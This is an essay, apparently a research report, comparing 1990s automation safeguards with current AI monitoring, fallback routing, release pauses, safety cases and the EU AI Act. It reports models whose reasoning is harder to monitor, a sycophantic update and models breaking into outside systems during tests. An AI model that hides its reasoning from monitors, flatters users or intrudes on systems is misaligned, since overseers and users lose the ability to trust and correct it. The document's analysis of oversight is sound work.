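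These changes are sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block a launch over behaviour. OpenAI published no limit on how often a model may flatter its users, so its staff still have to judge how much is too much. They would probably detect the same fault if it recurred. The next fault may be one nobody has thought of measuring, and the experts' unease is more useful for detecting that kind of fault than a new sycophancy test.

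### Monitoring conversations without correct answers

A bank can check a sample of accepted cheques and count the misreads, but a provider can't check most conversations with a chat assistant this way. If someone asks whether to leave a job, no clerk can supply a correct answer to compare with the reply. A question about tax does have a correct answer, but finding it may take an expert an hour, and the assistant may receive millions of questions that day.

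Providers therefore look mostly for signs of particular problems. User ratings are the easiest sign to collect, but the GPT-4o update showed that they can mislead. Providers also run classifiers that sort conversations into categories such as suspected fraud or attempts to build a weapon.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method from Anthropic in which the assistant does the sorting itself. After Claude replies, a short instruction prompts it to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a few words. The paper reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

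On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Because harmful conversations are rare, these false flags can still outnumber the correct ones. If 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, the method would catch 780 of them but also flag almost 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 14 would be harmful. The urgency score matters because it lets reviewers start with the worst cases.

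The 78% also measures agreement with another program, whereas people labelled the postal test deck. Harmful conversations that both the classifier and Claude overlook do not count as misses. Whatever led Claude to answer a harmful request may also keep it from recognising the request as harmful. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

A classifier finds only the categories its designers thought of. To find others, a provider can have a model summarize each conversation without names or other private details, group similar summaries, and show staff only the larger groups to protect privacy. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. Telecom Italia's engineers did something similar when they grouped transferred calls and discovered that people were asking for Ikea. Groups of summaries can reveal, for example, that many accounts have suddenly begun requesting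 the same kind of fake product review. They are less likely to reveal a rare fault, because staff don't see the small groups.

This monitoring requires the provider to keep some conversations. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic retains requests to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days for safety monitoring, but does not train models on them. That may be long enough to investigate a suspicious account, but it is too short for someone who discovers three months later that the assistant's advice on a contract was wrong, unless they kept a copy.

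All these methods are better at finding misuse than mistakes. If a polite user asks for the dose of a common medicine and the assistant gives ten times the right amount, the conversation looks harmless, the user may be satisfied, and the summary would record only that somebody asked about a medicine. A hospital that wants to know how often this happens still needs people to check a sample of answers.

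### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor that reads only text can miss something the model has processed but not written down. Such monitors may be missing more over time, even though developers also search the reasoning that models write out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

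Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives both findings as reasons for Anthropic to develop monitors that examine the numbers inside the network as it works. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to focus on explaining their mechanisms fully, but now puts more effort into research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating those numbers into readable text.

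Such a monitor could in principle help when an agent does not mention a missing contract, because the network's internal activity may show that the model had detected that the file was missing. In earlier research, small programs that read this kind of activity could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, which makes the idea plausible.

Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One problem is that they are hard to test, because a translation of internal activity can be fluent but wrong, and nobody can read the network directly to find out what the translation should have said. Researchers can plant a known fact or aim in a model and see whether the monitor finds it, but aims that arise by accident may look different inside the network. Outsiders also have reason to be cautious about Anthropic's monitoring in general, because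 METR thought in its October review that it was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

### Refusing a request or passing it to a weaker model

Once a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists six models with classifiers that can do this: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The developer's program receives a marker showing that the classifier refused the request and which policy area was involved. A company can therefore count these refusals separately from cases in which the model did not know the answer. However, the refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors could pass it on as if the job were done.

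The developer can usually send the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's own chat product does some of this automatically. Anthropic says that classifiers check every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that these models visibly fall back to Opus models for offensive cybersecurity and for much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. Opus 5 and 5.5 work similarly but for fewer requests, which go to a less capable model or get no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

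Fable 5 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 is worse at biology and can give a malicious user less help, whereas a cheque reader sent hard cases to a clerk who could read them better. Chow's rule does not cover correct answers that cause harm, but a similar calculation can show when to reroute a request. Suppose a weaker answer costs an honest researcher $20 in lost time, and a strong answer to a malicious user causes $10 million of harm on average. If the weaker model gave the malicious user no useful help, rerouting would reduce the expected loss whenever more than about one request in 500,000 was malicious.

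At that threshold, nearly everyone who gets the weaker model is honest. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The decision is reasonable for the public as a whole, but toxicologists, whose field is on the list, bear much of the burden.

Rerouting also complicates a customer's own tests. If a hospital tests Fable 5.1 on questions about poisoning, an Opus model may answer some of them, and a later change to the classifier could alter which questions go to which model, even if both models stay the same. The hospital therefore needs to record which model gave each answer. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and made Fable's safeguards visible to users, so customers can now see when a request has gone to another model.

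### Human staff at an Australian bank

Most chat assistants have no equivalent of the cheque reader's clerk, but companies that use AI for customer service often keep staff who can take over. How many staff they need depends on how many customers the AI satisfies, a number that is easy to overestimate.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the employees and acknowledged that it had not properly assessed which jobs it needed. It let them keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave.

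Even the bank's figure would hardly have justified the cuts. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the working week of nine people. To keep 45 people busy, each call would have had to last about 50 minutes. The staff may have had other duties, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve, but a count of avoided calls was clearly not enough evidence for the cuts. A customer who gives up on a bot and calls again an hour later might be counted as one avoided call and one new call.

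The reversal shows that a queue of waiting customers can be a better monitor than the machine's own statistics. It is not evidence that the bot misunderstood people, since the bank published no error rate for it. The timing was fortunate because the employees were still available in August. A company that discovers such a problem after a year may have to recruit and train new ones.

### Holding back a release

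OpenAI withdrew its update after the public had used it. A provider can also hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced such a pause in November 2026 in an essay about slowing AI development. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models because its misuse classifiers were, in his words, "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

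This fallback disrupts customers least, because they keep the models they already use. Anthropic gives up revenue and some of its lead over competitors. The decision resembles a bank's refusal to install a cheque reader that makes too many errors, except that the bank was the buyer and had a numerical threshold of 1%. Anthropic judges its own classifiers and has not published the standard they must meet. Because that standard concerns misuse, a model could meet it and still invent diagnoses.

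Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay, and some news reports confused the two. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted this. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues in the meantime, so the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His estimate does not apply to the pause on general release, which is meant to keep the public from using a model before its filters are ready.

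Both decisions were voluntary, and Anthropic can reverse them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block a release that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects bitter disputes over when to block a release, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but prefers government decisions to letting each company judge its own models.

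## Why some practices survived and others did not

If governments gain the power to block dangerous releases, they will revive the 1990s practice of outside approval before launch, but only for the gravest risks. The table shows how this and eight other practices have fared with general models. "Rebuilt by deployers" means the model's maker does not supply the practice, but some businesses that use the model have added it. A dash means there is too little public evidence to judge.

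| Practice | 1990s example | AI scribes | General models reading documents | Chat assistants and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error limit | Banks, 1% of cheques | Lost | Rebuilt by deployers | Lost |
| Test on the user's own traffic | AT&T, with live calls | Rebuilt by deployers | Rebuilt by deployers | Rebuilt by deployers |
| Confidence threshold | Cheque readers | Lost | Rebuilt by deployers | Changed |
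| Cross-check with other information | Deposit totals | Lost | Rebuilt by deployers | Lost |
| Human queue for doubtful cases | Postal keyers | Changed | Kept | Lost |
| Learning from refused cases | Telecom Italia | Lost | Changed | Changed |
| Staged launch | NYNEX | Rebuilt by deployers | – | Changed |
| Return to an older version | USPS, with a backup server | – | Changed | Changed |
| Outside assessment | FDA, for PAPNET | Changed | – | Changed |

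These marks are judgements about the best-documented cases, so they probably make current practice look better than it is. OCBC set error limits for its document reader, but most businesses do not publish what they do. Returning to an older version has clearly become easier. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while the closest recorded equivalent from the 1990s is the second server in each postal reader.

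Scribes have lost four of the nine practices, while document readers have lost none, as far as anyone can tell. They each use general models for one well-defined job, so a good explanation has to account for this difference.

### A general model has no single task

Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 1% of the emails it rewords and in 20% of its answers about tax. A customer who sends it nine emails for every tax question will get errors in 2.9% of its work. A customer who sends nine tax questions for every email will get errors in 18.1%. No single error rate is true for both customers, and the maker doesn't know which of them will sign up.

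The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that general models have so many possible applications that evaluating their safety has become "intractable". She proposes adapting a practice from self-driving cars, whose engineers write down the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general.

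Khlaaf proposes that developers describe an AI system's application, its users, how data enter and leave it, the groups it could harm and the assets at stake. They would then list the hazards under those conditions and rate each by probability and severity. For an AI scribe, the description might specify one doctor and one patient in a quiet room, with the doctor checking the note. A ward round with five people talking would fall outside that description and need its own assessment.

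Other safety engineers agree that limits are needed. Kurd and Kelly wanted a safety case to show that a neural network could safely perform "a specified function". Ryan and McDermid write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that every safety case should describe where the system will operate.

The results on abstention fit this explanation well, since models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on another. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes does not fit, because the province was buying a product for a single task and had notes to grade, but it gave accuracy 20 points out of 530 and set no minimum. Khlaaf's proposal also has a drawback, because much of a general model's value lies in small jobs that nobody listed. Requiring a risk assessment before somebody converts a recipe to metric units would be unreasonable, so any workable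 version has to focus on uses where errors do serious harm.

### Who writes the requirement and who pays for mistakes

The banks set their own 1% limit and paid for many of the corrections. People who followed bad advice from the withdrawn GPT-4o update bore the consequences but had no say in how the model was tested.

This separation is older than chat assistants. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes MIDAS, a program Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Michigan had chosen the program, but its errors harmed claimants. In New York, the transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

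Raji and colleagues examined 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into impossible tasks, faulty engineering, failures after launch, and false or misleading claims by sellers. They argue that both critics and promoters of AI tend to assume that a product works and go straight to questions of bias or misuse. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market.

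Most of the systems in the sample had one task, and all the failures happened before ChatGPT was released. Buyers were therefore skipping basic validation before general models became popular, which is evidence that generality is not the main reason. The sample comes from publicised incidents, though, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of products fail.

The paper called fears of losing control of very capable AI "extremely premature". That claim has held up poorly, because by 2026 models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. The paper's main argument still holds, because a very capable model may be unfit for a particular job. Epoch found that none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any task.

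A company may test a system poorly even when it would bear the cost of the system's mistakes. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia would have borne much of the cost of an inadequate voice bot, yet it cut 45 jobs without properly assessing which ones it needed. By contrast, women with missed cancers would have suffered most from PAPNET's errors, but PAPNET had the most thorough trial of any 1990s system described here because the FDA could keep it off the market. A regulator can require testing when the people at risk are in no position to do so.

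### Refusing may cost a chat product its appeal

When a cheque reader refused a cheque, a clerk typed the amount, and the bank's customer never knew. But users notice at once when a chat assistant abstains, and they may try a competitor. GPT-5.5 nearly always guessed when it did not know an answer, which fits this explanation.

But Anthropic routinely annoys some customers by passing their biology requests to a weaker model. It probably accepts this because a biological attack carried out with Claude's help would harm thousands of people and could ruin the company, whereas an invented citation harms one user.

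It is plausible that some practices disappeared because users disliked them, but there is little direct evidence for this, since developers rarely publish how many users leave after reading "I don't know". User appeal also doesn't explain why AI medical scribes lost the confidence score, as a doctor would presumably welcome a note with the doubtful doses highlighted. The obstacle for scribes looks more technical, because a second model rewrites the transcript.

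### Queues of people do not scale

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Suppose each asked ten questions a week and OpenAI passed 1% of them to people who needed ten minutes per question. The company would need about 208,000 full-time staff, compared with the roughly 32,000 keyers USPS employed at its peak.

Those keyers could type 19 billion images in 1997 because each image took only a few seconds and anyone who could read an address could do the work. A queue for a chat assistant would be harder to staff even at the same volume, because it would need tax lawyers, pharmacists and Latin teachers, and each question would have to reach the right one. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem when it reviewed every GPT-3 application by hand, and it stopped as the number of developers grew.

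AI scribes do not fit this explanation, because a qualified reviewer, the doctor, is present at every consultation. But the scribe doesn't mark which parts of its notes to check. A score that flagged the riskiest tenth of sentences would let the doctor read those far more carefully, provided that they contained most of the serious errors.

### Habits from web software

Companies that run websites release changes often, judge them by what users click, and undo those that go wrong. OpenAI handled the withdrawn GPT-4o update this way. The method works well when mistakes do no lasting harm and clicks measure what the company wants to know, as with the colour of a button, but less well for advice about medicines.

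The main evidence for this explanation is the resemblance, which does not prove where the habits came from. OpenAI's history counts against it, because the company began by reviewing every application. Growth may explain why it stopped those reviews just as well as engineering culture does. Telephone companies could be impatient too. In 1992, AT&T's main operators' union accused the company of launching before it had finished testing.

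### When a program can check the answer

General models can do without most of the old safeguards if something else reliably catches their errors. Mathematics is the clearest case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Every step of the proof is written in a formal language, and a program confirmed that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

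With such a checker, the model's error rate hardly matters. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and each costs $5 in computing. A correct proof then costs $500 on average, and the checker discards the 99 failures. If a mathematician had to spend a day reading each attempt, the same proof would take 100 days. Under Chow's rule, the model should always try, because an error costs only $5.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

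Other work allows weaker checks. A deposit total catches most misread cheques, and the official address list catches many misread envelopes. Someone who doubts a figure from an invoice can check it against the page in seconds. A doubtful sentence in a clinical note is much harder to check, because it may summarise several minutes of speech and the hospital may have deleted the recording. How easily the output can be checked seems to best explain the difference between document readers and scribes in the table. It also fits chat assistants, whose answers about careers or relationships nobody can check.

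An easy check does not help if nobody has a reason to use it. Ontario's assessors found errors in the scribes' notes, but the province still approved the products.

### Safety cases for general models

Anthropic's risk report is part of a wider attempt to apply safety cases to frontier AI. The method began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues for using it in AI. A developer states a safety objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer must show otherwise. Writing out the argument helps reviewers find its weak steps. Unlike a fixed checklist, a safety case also lets developers choose new methods as models change.

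Khlaaf insists on a specific use, but Buhl and colleagues expect that a model will often be released widely to people who use it however they like. Their example still requires the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million. They can set a numerical limit like this because a disaster counts whatever the user was doing, whereas a mistake in a tax return counts only if somebody asked about tax. A general model can therefore have a stated limit for some harms, though not for ordinary errors.

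No test could confirm this limit directly, since that would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster. The example relies instead on the argument that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, that critics say safety cases create false assurance, and that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable one for much more dangerous models.

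Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", or adopting safety engineering terms but weakening their meanings. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit for a specific application, and the limit comes from a separate judgement about how much risk society will accept. They object that Google DeepMind's framework derives a target from the safety case itself, which means the developer helps set the standard it must meet.

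They contrast this with the approach of the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which were acceptable. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In computer security, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. Khlaaf and Myers West consider the AI version closer to stress testing.

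They mainly worry that military buyers may assume anything called a safety case meets defence standards. This is a serious risk in procurement, but the tests behind the label still have value, and METR was able to judge Anthropic's evidence on its merits. Starr's principle also matters less when the stakes are small. For example, banks chose their 1% limit without public debate, and few people would say one was needed.

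In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue for keeping safety cases but starting them earlier. They complain that AI developers mostly argue about the finished model at release. Aircraft are safe, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because test aircraft did not crash. By the same reasoning, a developer worried about chemical weapons should consider changing the training as well as testing the result, and should keep the safety case up to date until it retires the model. They warn that a case written only to justify a release can become "paper safety", a formality that does not change what the company was going to do.

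This is sound advice, but it will probably give less assurance for a language model than for a jet engine. Khlaaf pointed out in 2023 that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. So engineers can make every decision carefully and still be surprised by the result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Abilities emerge unpredictably, behaviour varies with the prompt, and the risks shift when somebody adapts the model or connects it to new tools. The paper proposes reusable templates so developers can revise a safety case as the system changes. Templates would make revision quicker but cannot supply evidence about a new ability.

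### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches, with some duties for the makers of general models and others for particular high-risk uses. The duties for general models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Every maker of a general model must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

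Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public or the market. *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model and document attempts to make it behave harmfully. The European Commission's *Recital 114* allows internal or external tests "as appropriate", so the law does not always require an outside tester. None of these duties sets an error rate for a particular job.

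For high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and some medical devices, the Act restores part of what the banks had. Under *Article 15*, as the European Commission publishes it, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to make it robust. The Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, so no equivalent of the 1% limit applies unless a technical standard or a buyer sets one.

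If a bank adapts a general assistant to decide who gets a loan, *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank takes on these duties. The original supplier must help by providing documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the bank access for testing. A July 2026 amendment specified this help and made refusing to provide it punishable by fines. This could be very useful to a bank that cannot inspect the internals of the model it rents.

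However, the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy would meet this condition, because it permits high-stakes decisions as long as a person reviews them. A separate paragraph still requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it, which may partly make up for this exception.

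The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and without them providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant.

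Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, few systems built on general models will stay exempt for long.
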